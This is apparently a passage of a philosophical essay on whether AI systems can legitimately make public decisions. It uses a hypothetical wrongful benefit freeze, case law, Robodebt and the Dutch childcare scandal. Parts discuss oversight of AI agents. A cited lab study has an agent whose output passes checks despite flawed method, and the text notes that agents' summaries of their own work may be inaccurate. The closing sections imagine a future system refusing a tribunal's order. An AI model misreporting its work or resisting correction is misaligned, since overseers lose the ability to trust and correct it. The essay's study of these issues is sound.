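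*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) describes what was missing as an unbroken chain of authorisation between a decision and the people whom the decision-makers represent. Without it, officials can make a show of responsibility but cannot bear it. In Hallam's case, the chain would have to run from voters through the legislature and the agency to the director's settings. The link between the legislature and the agency is probably the weakest, because the legislature may never have allowed the agency to stop a payment on suspicion without an official's approval.

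### Hobbes on hospitals and bridges

Thomas Hobbes set out a theory of acting on someone else's authority in *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651). He calls someone who speaks or acts for another an "actor", and the person who owns those words and actions the "author". If a merchant authorises an agent to buy a ship and the agent signs the contract, the merchant has to pay as if he had signed it himself. But if the agent buys two ships, the merchant owes nothing for the second, because he did not authorise it.

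Hobbes says that a hospital or bridge can be represented by a "rector, master, or overseer", who might have authority to pay for its upkeep. Inanimate things cannot give anyone authority, so the overseer's authority must come from whoever owns or governs the thing he represents. Hobbes concludes that nobody could represent such things before there was a state. Pagan gods also held property through officials, but Hobbes argues that "an idol is nothing", so the officials' authority came from the state.

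With an AI overseer, a thing acts for people instead of a person acting for a thing. Part of Hobbes's theory still applies, because the agency can be an author and so can own what the system does. Hallam can then treat the freeze as the agency's act.

Hobbes's actors, however, can make promises and exceed their instructions. If an actor only pretends to have authority, Hobbes makes the actor keep the bargain, "there being no author but himself", so the agent who bought a second ship without permission must pay for it. The payment system might also exceed what the agency authorised, perhaps by freezing a payment over something irrelevant to eligibility. Hobbes's rule would then leave Hallam with nobody to pursue, because the agency did not authorise the freeze and the system cannot be an author.

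The agency could close this gap by accepting responsibility for everything the system does, including its mistakes. Hobbes allows for authority "without stint", which makes the author the owner of all the actor's actions. He also describes sureties, who promise to do something if another person fails to do it by a certain time. An agency could likewise promise to pay any eligible person whose money the system had held for more than three days. So Hobbes's theory can accommodate a machine if the people who authorise it give up the excuse that it exceeded its instructions. However, officials may not control the system well enough to make that promise responsibly.

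### Acting for people and acting in their name

Even if the agency accepted every mistake as its own, the freezes might not count as public decisions. The legal philosophers Dorfman and Harel (2024), in *Reclaiming the Public*, distinguish between acting for people and acting in their name. Parents often act for their children. Public institutions should act in citizens' name, so that citizens can regard the decisions as their own. Their argument about AI runs roughly as follows:

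1. For some decisions, such as criminal punishment, an institution has legitimacy only if it acts in citizens' name.
2. It acts in their name only if its decisions are consistent with their perspectives and they share responsibility for those decisions.
3. This requires that the public can understand the reasons for the decisions, take part in making them and challenge them.
4. Decisions by AI algorithms often fail to meet these conditions.
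5. So these decisions are not made in citizens' name, however good they are.

*Why Not Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), the book's chapter on AI, adds that the failure has a structural cause and is therefore unlikely to be temporary.

Dorfman and Harel illustrate the distinction with the Book of Exodus, in which Moses reads God's law to the Israelites and they promise to obey it. They accept that this law was by definition just, but still call the system despotic because the Israelites could not regard themselves as its authors. Hobbes would at least agree that the law was God's, since he has Moses govern in God's name. The same objection would apply to an AI system that never made a mistake, so making systems more accurate would not weaken it.

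Its conclusion is narrower than step 4 of the accountability argument, though. Dorfman and Harel think that, outside cases like criminal punishment, relying entirely on AI is undesirable because it erodes citizens' shared responsibility, but not necessarily illegitimate. That may well be true of benefit payments. Their argument also doesn't depend on whether the decision-maker is a moral agent. They also deny that private individuals can run prisons in the public's name, and a private prison guard is as much a moral agent as a public one.

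It is also unclear whether every decision has to meet their three conditions or only the policy behind it. If every decision must, the caseworkers would have failed as well, because the public took no part in their decisions either. If only the policy must, a legislature could meet the conditions by holding a public debate on the payment system, deciding how suspicious a payment must look before a freeze, and setting up a tribunal for recipients. Dorfman and Harel could reply that people cannot properly debate a system whose criteria nobody can state. But this reply is weaker if the system can show which record led to a freeze.

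Their point about shared responsibility applies more directly to Hallam. If citizens' representatives had voted to accept 500 wrongful freezes in return for 4,500 correct ones, citizens would have to admit some part in what happened to her. As it was, the director set the level of suspicion, so citizens could honestly say that nobody had asked them.

Neli Frost gives a different account of what the public loses in *The Impoverished Publicness of Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024, excerpted on the Open Legal Blog Archive). She describes public administrations as "communities of practice" in which officials work out the public's interests by talking and arguing with each other and with elected representatives. They rely partly on practical knowledge that is hard to write down. Frost expects machine learning to undermine this process even if engineers overcome bias and opacity.

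For example, two caseworkers might discover over lunch that one warehouse's employment records keep matching the wrong people. If the agency replaces them both with software, it loses this way of finding errors. But its caseworkers wrongly stopped twice as many payments as the system does, so their shared knowledge did not protect recipients very well.

### Reasons that match the lawmaker's

Jebari and Hultin Rosenberg (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy*, focus more on the reasons for a decision than on who took part in it. On the theory they adopt, the decisions of officials and judges are democratically legitimate if and only if they serve the democratic lawmaker's ends and rest on publicly accessible reasons that align with those ends.

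A court may fine a motorist because a camera recorded her speed, but not because she drives a sports car and sports cars are statistically associated with speeding. Even if she was speeding, that second fine would be based on what other drivers do. Jebari and Hultin Rosenberg worry that machine learning often bases decisions about people on their resemblance to others in this way, and that it is too opaque for anyone to find out which resemblances mattered.

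Hallam's freeze does better on this test than one might expect. Suppose the law reserves the benefit for people without a job. The system froze her payment because a record listed her as employed. The record was false, but employment is the right kind of reason for a freeze. Suppose instead that the system had frozen her payment because she had moved house twice and people who move often are more likely to be ineligible. That would have been the wrong kind of reason even if she turned out to be ineligible, because the legislature never made moving house a ground for losing the benefit.

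Jebari and Hultin Rosenberg think public agencies can legitimately use machine learning within an institution that is itself public and gives reasons. The agency must explain publicly why it uses the system, and people must be able to appeal to something other than another automated process. They also think nothing is lost when software takes over a step that officials never explained, such as recognising a driver from the photograph on her licence.

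This supports the institutional objection, but the safeguards it relies on are not sufficient unless the appeal considers what the person did. A legislature could debate and pass a law that fined people for owning sports cars, with a right of appeal to a human judge. If the judge only checked whether a driver owned a sports car, the driver would have a public explanation and an appeal, but no reason that concerned her own driving.

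Other people must also be able to check the system. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, argues that reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine that power over them is legitimate and properly authorised. The other 82,999 recipients would learn little from a private letter to Hallam. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, similarly argues that common ways of explaining algorithms can leave people dependent on others, and calls for explanations that help the public scrutinise those in power. For example, the agency could publish how many freezes relied on employment records alone and how many of those it had to reverse.

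### Applying a rule and exercising discretion

Australia's general interest charge shows both why tax penalties seem a good precedent for AI overseers and where the comparison fails. When someone pays tax late, interest builds up at a set rate, so anyone can check the amount by calculation. But the Commissioner of Taxation can cancel some or all of the charge if, for example, special circumstances make this "fair and reasonable". Parliament left that decision to the commissioner's discretion because no calculation can settle what is fair.

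The distinction is not always so clear. A traffic engineer uses discretion when he decides how long a light stays red, but he decides in advance and for everyone. Once he has set the timing, he can work out what the light will do at any moment, so when he authorises the signal he also authorises its results.

The payment system is only partly like this. The director set the threshold for treating a payment as suspicious, and whether Hallam has a job is a question of fact. But the system learned from past cases how much weight to give an employment record whose details do not quite match. No official chose that weight, and perhaps none knew what it was. The director authorised a method without being able to predict its results.

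A director who hires a caseworker cannot predict all her decisions either, so unpredictability cannot be the whole problem. But the director expects the caseworker to use her own judgement. If she decides that a doubtful record is enough to stop a woman's only income, at least one person has considered the question, even if badly. When the payment system stops that income, it may be that nobody has ever considered whether such a record is enough.

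### A letter that nobody read

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), three judges of the Federal Court of Australia had to decide what follows when an agency sends something that looks like a decision but that nobody has considered. Joseph Pintarich owed about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest, and had asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An official entered some details into a template for bulk letters and did not read the letter before it was sent. In it, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" an estimated amount of interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later refused to cancel most of the interest.

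All three judges thought the letter naturally meant that the lump sum would settle the whole debt, but two of them still ruled against Pintarich. They held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The official had never reached a conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision to cancel it. The two judges accepted that this might seem unfair, but thought such a situation was unlikely to arise very often.

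The third judge, Justice Kerr, doubted that it would stay rare. Government departments were already using automated systems for bulk decisions, with no human involved unless someone asked for a review. He argued that the legal concept of a decision had to keep up, and that an agency should not be able to disown an apparent decision because an official had meant something else. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it had too little prospect of success.

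The software in *Pintarich* was a letter template rather than AI, but the majority's test would have odd effects on Hallam's case. Nobody reached a conclusion about her payment before the system froze it, so the agency may not have made a decision. Pintarich lost because he needed a decision in his favour and there was none. The lack of a decision might help Hallam win, if the law allowed the agency to stop her benefit only by deciding to do so. But if she could appeal only against a decision, she might have nothing to appeal against. The majority accepted that their test might not suit every issue, so another court could avoid this result.

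An Israeli court took a more helpful approach in a case about a municipality's use of AI. According to a translation by the law firm Afik & Co., the court reasoned that an authority that relies "blindly" on an AI system has in essence exercised no discretion, so its decision can be challenged as arbitrary. On this approach, there is still a decision, but the lack of human thought behind it gives Hallam a reason to have it overturned.

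Australian courts have since moved closer to Kerr's view, without clearly abandoning the majority's. Moray & Agnew's *Actions speak louder than intent* describes *eSafety Commissioner v Baumgarten* (2026), in which the Full Court of the Federal Court unanimously held that whether an action is a decision under a statute depends largely on its objective character. The decision-maker's own belief is relevant but not decisive. *Baumgarten* was about which official actions a court or tribunal can review, whereas *Pintarich* was about whether anyone had used a particular power, so some powers may still require a mental process.

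Legislatures can avoid the problem by giving computers explicit authority. Kerr pointed to Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, which lets computer programs make decisions that count as an agency's own. In Britain, a tax tribunal cancelled a late-filing penalty in 2017 because a computer had issued it and the law required an officer to do so. Parliament responded in 2020 by retrospectively allowing the tax authority to use computers for such tasks.

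The Robodebt commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions in Australia. A more limited reform takes effect on 10 December 2026, when privacy policies must include key details about automated decision-making (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Automated Decision Making*, 2025). This disclosure requirement does not give anyone the legal power to let a computer make decisions.

### What authorisation can transfer

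A law like the one on business names can give a program's output legal force. It can also make the agency responsible for that output. Hallam can then appeal against the freeze and claim what it cost her, and the agency cannot reply that nobody made a decision. None of this requires the program to be a moral agent. The institutional objection therefore shows that step 4 of the accountability argument does not hold as a general rule.

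But authorisation cannot make it true that someone considered Hallam's situation. A legislature can treat the system's output as the agency's decision, just as it can treat a letter as delivered two days after posting even if the letter went missing.

This limit matters only where a person is owed that consideration. A traffic light can turn red without anyone thinking about a particular driver, but someone arguably has to think about a particular recipient before the agency takes away her only income. Neither a new legal definition of a decision nor an official's unthinking approval would meet that requirement.

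Gadi Perl, who has worked with Harel on whether AI decisions can be public, argues in *Beyond the Human in the Loop* that the usual reliance on human oversight does not adequately protect people's rights. Perl proposes adapting the rules of due process to AI instead. For Hallam, due process could mean a warning and a chance to reply before the agency stopped her money.

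## Whether the people behind the system can answer for it

A law that makes the agency responsible for its payment system helps Denise Hallam only if someone there explains the freeze to her and loses something if the explanation fails. Some philosophers doubt that anyone behind a learning system deserves to be held responsible in this way. Experience with real systems suggests instead that several people may deserve it, but the consequences may reach the wrong one or nobody.

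### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias holds that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With ordinary machines, the manufacturer passes control to the user through an operating manual that explains how the machine will behave. Even a candle has an implicit manual. If someone burns down his house with an ordinary candle, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to explode.

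No manual can reliably describe how a machine will behave if it keeps learning after it is sold. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will fall, but could not have predicted this wait, because the lift had changed its own settings. It learns by trial and error, so it will make some errors. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such a machine to be justly held responsible for what it does. He thinks society is unlikely to give these machines up, so it faces a responsibility gap, in which blame for a harm seems due but no one meets the conditions for being blamed.

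He also considers the obvious remedy of having an expert check every result. His example is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. If a pathologist were available to check each diagnosis, nobody would need the program. The payment agency has a similar problem, since checking all million payments by hand would mean rehiring the caseworkers.

The director could not have foreseen that the system would freeze Hallam's payment, but could have foreseen from its record that it would wrongly freeze about 500 payments a year and that some of the people affected would have no other income. So even if nobody is responsible for the system's choice of Hallam, the director is responsible for accepting errors of that kind and for how long the agency takes to correct them.

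Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can accommodate new technologies. Kiener goes further in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), arguing that harm caused by AI leaves an abundance of responsible people. In his view, a person must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong. He borrows the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. It would be callous of the driver to say that this had nothing to do with him. The parents are entitled to hear what happened and to be assured that he took care, even if all he can say is that he did his best and failed.

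Kiener admits that this argument is not conclusive, and many philosophers would say that the driver has nothing to answer for, because the accident did not reflect any judgement he made. If Kiener is right, though, Hallam could demand an explanation from the software company, the procurement office, the director and the supervisor, who all contributed to the freeze and arguably all had a duty to guard against it. But people who are answerable in this sense can still escape blame by showing that they took due care, so Kiener's argument supports only one half of accountability, the duty to explain. Kiener also recognises a practical drawback of abundance, which is that each of the four parties can refer Hallam to the other three.

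Another reply is that someone can fill the gap by accepting responsibility in advance. In 2015 the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a senior military commander could sign a "blank check" for whatever autonomous weapons went on to do, as a condition of holding the post. This works better for some kinds of responsibility than others. A man can pay his brother's speeding fine, but offering to pay doesn't make him a dangerous driver. Likewise, the director could promise to explain every wrongful freeze and to have the agency pay for it, and Hallam could hold the director to that. But the promise could not make the director blameworthy for an error that reasonable care would not have prevented.

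Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, accepts that such gaps may exist but thinks they do little harm. People fear them because the threat of blame, damages and punishment encourages those who build and run machines to be careful. Königs replies that a machine's autonomy does not excuse carelessness. If an engineer sends out a vehicle whose behaviour she cannot predict, without trying to reduce the risk to bystanders, she is to blame when it injures them. Any gap is therefore limited to harms that happen despite due care, where there is no careless behaviour to discourage. He adds that it may be fair to make people pay for damage even when they are blameless.

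Sparrow objected to autonomous weapons partly because he thinks that killing enemies when nobody can be responsible disrespects them by treating them like vermin. Königs answers that there are other ways to show respect, and that avoiding deaths matters more. This seems right in Hallam's case. An agency that had taken every reasonable precaution could still apologise to her and cover her arrears, and she would probably prefer that to an agency that had more accidents but could name someone to blame.

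Champagne responds in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* that a responsibility gap, like a calamity, has to bother someone. This is partly a dispute about words. Königs could agree that victims mind having no one to blame and still deny that the lack of a culprit makes anyone less careful. Danaher (2022) even welcomes some gaps in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. For example, if a hospital has one bed and two dying patients, leaving the choice to a machine might spare a doctor the guilt. The agency could have telephoned Hallam before the freeze, so this was not a tragic choice of that kind.

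Königs has the stronger argument, but he assumes that someone can tell who took due care and that those who did not will face the consequences. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the idea of a gap with two more precise concepts, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". The second fits the payment agency well, where the supervisor watches a system that the director controls.

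### Moral crumple zones

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. An Observer column, also called *Moral crumple zones*, reports her point that the roles are reversed, because the operator absorbs the damage and protects the technology. Its examples include the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of a crashed Air France jet, and the safety driver in an Uber test car.

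That car killed Elaine Herzberg on the night of 18 March 2018, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react.

The investigators also found serious faults at Uber. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while the software was driving. A few months before the crash, it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and it did little to check that the remaining driver was paying attention.

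In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Vasquez, charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. Uber paid a private settlement to members of Herzberg's family, but the only person convicted had the least say in how the test worked.

Vasquez is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone, because she could brake and had a duty to watch the road. But people are known to be bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, and Uber could have planned for that. The case also differs from a responsibility gap, because there were several people at Uber to blame for decisions that investigators criticised.

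The payment agency could easily treat its supervisor the same way. It could tell Hallam, accurately, that a named official could have lifted her freeze on the first day and failed to. That official had about 24 minutes for each case and no say over how suspicious a payment had to look before the system froze it.

### Discretion and something to lose

Schmitz and Bryson try to rule out such arrangements in public agencies. They use the term "ethics sink" for a structure in which responsibility disappears because people wrongly attribute it to an AI system. In their view, ethics sinks result from choices about how to design the software and the institution, so an agency can avoid them. They propose three rules:

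1. Maintain clear and just human lines of accountability for every decision that an AI system affects.
2. Ensure that people can verify that the system's outputs are correct and appropriate.
3. Introduce AI only where it does not damage the agency's legitimacy or its stewardship, meaning its role in keeping government stable over the long term.

The first rule holds only if whoever is accountable has both discretion and an aversion to punishment. A person in a moral crumple zone has something to lose but no real discretion. Someone can also have discretion but nothing to lose, such as a consultant who chooses the system's settings and leaves before the first complaint arrives.

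The supervisor in Hallam's case has a job to lose, but can only lift freezes one at a time. The director, who chose to let the system freeze payments outright, has much more discretion. Whether the director has anything to lose depends on the agency. If directors move to a better post every two years and nobody reviews their past decisions, the agency fails the first rule even if the director's name is on every letter.

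The third rule matters because officials differ. Schmitz and Bryson draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that public services benefit from having staff with varied moral outlooks, some of whom will question an instruction or report wrongdoing. Suppose a new government told the agency to triple its freezes before an election. A hundred caseworkers might object, leak the order or quietly delay carrying it out. With the system in place, the director could carry it out by changing one setting. Caseworkers can also delay good reforms, and Schmitz and Bryson accept that stability can conflict with carrying out what the legislature wants.

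They are optimistic about the second rule. An official can often tell whether a system is working by comparing what goes in with what comes out, without understanding what happens inside. If a program highlights the points on which two documents disagree, anyone can check its work by reading them. The supervisor could similarly compare the details on Hallam's employment record with those in her file. They consider such checks feasible wherever an agency starts from laws people can read and produces decisions people can understand.

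### What supervisors can see

Recent fieldwork gives reasons to doubt this, at least for AI agents that carry out many steps on their own. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, studies a computational biology laboratory that tests how well such agents do ordinary research tasks.

In one task, an agent had data on a group of fruit flies exposed to a small light that switched on and off. It was supposed to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average the results across the group. Its final figures fell within the permitted margin, so it would have passed if the researchers had checked only the output. But the lead researcher called the answer "numerically right but methodologically wrong", because a review of the agent's steps showed that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That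 fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

This is a problem for the view that comparing inputs with outputs is enough. A benefits system could make the same kind of mistake by freezing an ineligible person's payment for a reason unrelated to eligibility. A supervisor who checked only eligibility would count that as a success, and the system would go on to apply the same faulty reasoning to someone like Hallam.

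Reading through an agent's steps takes a long time. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to find the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages, which produced a log of 7,230 words. At 250 words a minute, reading it would take 29 minutes, longer than the payment supervisor has for a whole case. The supervisor could ask the agent for a summary instead, but its account of what it did may be wrong.

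Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight requires knowing what the system can and cannot do, being able to observe what it does, having control over it, and being able to intervene in time. Companies tend to offer a way to intervene, often a pause button or a request for approval, because it is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. But a pause button is little help to someone who cannot tell when to press it. More reliable agents can be harder to supervise, because people stop expecting mistakes. The payment supervisor, who finds nothing wrong with nine freezes out of ten, could easily do the same.

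Oversight could be harder or easier in a public agency than in the laboratory. The laboratory's researchers were experts whose job was to find the agents' mistakes, so an official with a queue of cases would probably do worse. But the payment system makes one kind of decision and can show the record behind it, so its decisions are far simpler to check than a long chain of analysis. Passi and Singh want organisations to give supervisors enough time, training and authority, and to settle in advance who may halt a system, inspect its records or demand an independent review.

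### What EU law requires

The European Union has made some of these conditions legal duties. Its Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 classes as high-risk those systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or revoke them. If Hallam's agency were in an EU country, the Act would almost certainly cover its payment system.

Article 14 requires the system's provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 86 gives a person in Hallam's position a right to a clear explanation of the system's role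 in the decision.

These duties resemble the conditions Passi and Singh describe, but they do not require an official to approve each freeze before it takes effect. They also set no minimum time for a supervisor, though one could argue that 24 minutes is too little "support". The Act also lets each member state decide how far its regulators may fine public authorities. An agency could therefore have a legal duty to organise proper oversight but face no fine for neglecting it.

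The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind, as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. For now, recipients must rely mainly on older rules.

The most relevant rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. It generally bars decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. National law can authorise such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a public agency might still be subject to Article 22 if an official approves whatever the system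 proposes.

These laws do more to secure explanations than to determine who bears the cost of mistakes. They can oblige an agency to appoint a capable supervisor and to give Hallam reasons, which would partly answer Perl's complaint that human oversight alone protects people poorly. Whether the agency works to prevent mistakes may depend more on who pays for them.

### Who pays for the errors

A different agency might have a worse system, one that reviews a million payments a year and wrongly freezes 2% of them, or 20,000. Each wrongful freeze costs the recipient $300 in late fees, borrowing and lost time, so recipients lose $6 million a year. An independent audit would cost $2 million a year and cut the error rate to 0.5%, or 5,000 wrongful freezes. Recipients would then lose $1.5 million a year, a saving of $4.5 million. That is $2.5 million more than the audit costs, so the agency ought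 to buy the audit.

| | Without the audit | With the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful freezes | 20,000 | 5,000 |
| Loss to recipients | $6 million | $1.5 million |
| Cost of the audit | – | $2 million |
| Agency's bill if it pays for no errors | $0 | $2 million |
| Agency's bill if it pays for every error | $6 million | $3.5 million |

The audit costs the agency $2 million if it pays nothing for its errors, and saves it a net $2.5 million if it compensates every victim in full. The agency saves money only if it pays for more than four ninths (about 44%) of the harm, because four ninths of $4.5 million is $2 million.

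A law that promises full compensation may therefore not be enough. Suppose only a third of the victims claim. The agency then pays out $2 million without the audit and $500,000 with it. The audit saves it $1.5 million, so skipping the audit is still cheaper. The law could fix this by making the agency compensate people automatically, or by tripling the payment for each successful claim.

HMRC's Child Benefit scheme suggests how weak this incentive can be. On the National Audit Office's figures, about 14,000 of its suspensions involved families who proved eligible or whose cases ended after a payroll check. By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation, or about 23 pence for each of those suspensions. Such a small sum gave HMRC almost no financial reason to keep the payroll check at the start of the process.

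The calculation also helps show what due care means. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a person is negligent if they fail to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. The audit is easily such a precaution. If the agency knows about it and refuses to buy it, Königs could say that 15,000 of the wrongful freezes result from carelessness, which leaves a responsibility gap for at most the other 5,000.

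A public agency pays compensation out of taxes, however, so the director may lose nothing. This is a human version of Hu and Rong's worry about sanctions that do not reach whatever makes the decisions. A legislature could take the money from the budget the director controls, or make the director's reappointment depend partly on the error rate. Either measure could tempt the director to hide errors, so someone else would need to count them.

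### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits affair

Governments eventually paid large sums over two of the best-known failures of automated benefit administration, but it is less clear that the people who made the decisions suffered much for them.

Vinge and Fjaestad (2025), in *Algorithmic Rule*, a collection on AI in public administration, observe that most AI scandals come from institutions that were unprepared for the software or failed to take responsibility for it, rather than from the technology itself, so programmers cannot explain how they happened. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a good example. Nobody could blame an unpredictable machine, because the scheme's central calculation, averaging a year's income, was simple enough to do on paper, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that it did not match the law.

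According to figures in a 2021 Federal Court judgment, the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. It refunded that money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in a class action settlement. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

The officials and ministers had to explain themselves in public to the Royal Commission, which reported in 2023, about eight years after the scheme began. Scott Morrison, who had taken the proposal to cabinet as social services minister and later became prime minister, gave evidence and rejected the finding that he had allowed cabinet to be misled. In 2024 a public service inquiry found that twelve current and former officials, including two former department heads, had broken the code of conduct 97 times. The inquiry could not penalise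 those who had already left. In February 2025 the National Anti-Corruption Commission reversed an earlier refusal and agreed to investigate six people the Royal Commission had referred to it.

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters during the 2010s and ordered many of them to repay years of childcare benefit, sometimes over a missing signature. It used a risk-scoring model to choose which applications to examine, and one factor in the model was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials then reviewed the high-risk applications by hand, but Amnesty International reported in 2021 that they received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. The human reviewers therefore lacked the knowledge that Passi and Singh consider essential.

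A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The prime minister, Mark Rutte, stayed on as caretaker and then led the next government. The state promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim. By 2025 it had recognised roughly 40,000, which implies a total of at least €1.2 billion. The data protection authority also fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 and €3.7 million in 2022, but the fines moved money within the state. Prosecutors declined to prosecute the tax authority, partly because Dutch law gives state bodies immunity for tasks that only they can perform.

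Both cases show that an institution can be made to answer and pay for what its systems do, as the institutional reply to the accountability argument requires. But victims had to wait years for lawyers, journalists, members of parliament and official inquiries to establish what had happened. A single recipient like Hallam, with one month's benefit at stake, could not bring about an effort like that. She would need a quick appeal and automatic compensation that don't depend on a national scandal.

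The political consequences also matched individual responsibility poorly. When a government resigns, ministers who had little to do with the affair lose their posts along with those who had a great deal to do with it, and some of them can return. Senior officials often move on before anyone discovers a problem. A possible loss can influence a director's decision only if the director expects it when making the decision.

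### Albania's AI minister

The question of who answers for an AI system has come up unusually directly in Albania. The AI system Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on the government's public services website. In September, the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a minister who would gradually take over decisions on public tenders and make them free of corruption. In a video shown to members of parliament, Diella appeared as a woman in traditional dress and said it was there to help people, not to replace them.

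Diella is called a minister but cannot legally be one, because Albania's constitution allows only people who are eligible to sit in parliament to become ministers. The presidential decree on Diella made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. Rama therefore answers for it in law, much as the director answers for the payment system.

That arrangement could satisfy the first of Schmitz and Bryson's rules, since Rama has discretion and can lose office. But calling Diella a minister works against this, because it encourages people to think that the program made a decision and should explain it. A company that loses a tender needs to know which official set the criteria, who can change them and where to appeal, and it can't learn any of that from Diella's title.

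Diella's case also shows why the people responsible for a system matter. In December 2025 a court placed the head of the state agency that had developed Diella, and her deputy, under house arrest while anti-corruption prosecutors investigated whether they had rigged tenders. The investigation concerned the officials' own conduct and did not show that Diella had favoured anyone. But a program cannot keep tenders fair if the people who control it are corrupt, and prosecutors can put those people on trial.

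## Whether moral agency would make an AI overseer legitimate

Suppose the agency replaces its payment system with a future one that is a moral agent and can bear costs. The new system understands that a family can lose its home after losing a month's income, gives its real reasons, and has something to lose when it makes a mistake. The accountability argument would no longer rule it out, but step 4 states only a minimum condition. Denise Hallam's next-door neighbour is also a moral agent with savings and a reputation to lose, and he may know better than the agency whether she has a job. He still has no right to stop her benefit, because nobody gave him that role.

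A legislature could give the new system the role by statute. Some philosophers would worry that the system's agency had made matters worse, because Hallam would be subject to a will that she and her fellow citizens might be unable to control.

### Living at another's discretion

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination. One party dominates another if it can interfere in her choices as it pleases and she has no control over how it uses that power, even if it never interferes. Pettit's standard example is a slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes. The slave still depends on the master's permission and has every reason to keep the master happy.

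Pettit holds that only an agent can dominate, although the agent can be a group, such as a company. A flood can leave a family homeless, but it cannot dominate them because it has no will of its own, and neither does the present payment system. The new system could decide for its own reasons whether to freeze a payment, so the change that would let it answer to Hallam would also let it dominate her.

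The problem seems to come from agency itself rather than from moral agency. List's definition of an agent requires only that a system have goals and act on them, so a system could be an agent without understanding right and wrong. Such a system could perhaps dominate Hallam while being unable to answer to her, which would be worse than dealing with either a tool or a moral agent.

Kindness would not solve the problem either. Suppose the new system cares about the recipients and never wrongly freezes a payment. If it could start freezing payments wrongly tomorrow and nobody could stop it, the recipients would be in the same position as the slave. A well-treated pet is in a similar position, because its owner decides how it lives. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reports Elon Musk's view that superintelligence will make people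 "like pet Labradors".

Pettit does not object to all interference. He imagines someone who gives a friend the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If she asks for it that evening and he refuses, he interferes with her choice but does not dominate her, because she set the terms and can change them. An agency could be a little like that friend if recipients, together with other citizens, controlled when it could stop a payment. As a test for this kind of control, Pettit suggests asking whether people who lose out from a public decision can put it down to bad luck rather than a hostile will. Hallam could regard a mismatched employment record as bad luck, but she might wonder whether the new system was hostile to her unless a tribunal could examine its reasons and overrule it.

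On Pettit's view, then, a moral agent could be a legitimate overseer if people controlled it, but its agency might make it harder to control. The new system could refuse an improper order to freeze more payments, as some caseworkers would, and so protect recipients from the government. But it could also refuse a tribunal's order to release Hallam's money. Because the system handles every case, its refusal could block an order completely, whereas a hundred caseworkers would rarely all refuse the same order.

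### Being ranked below someone

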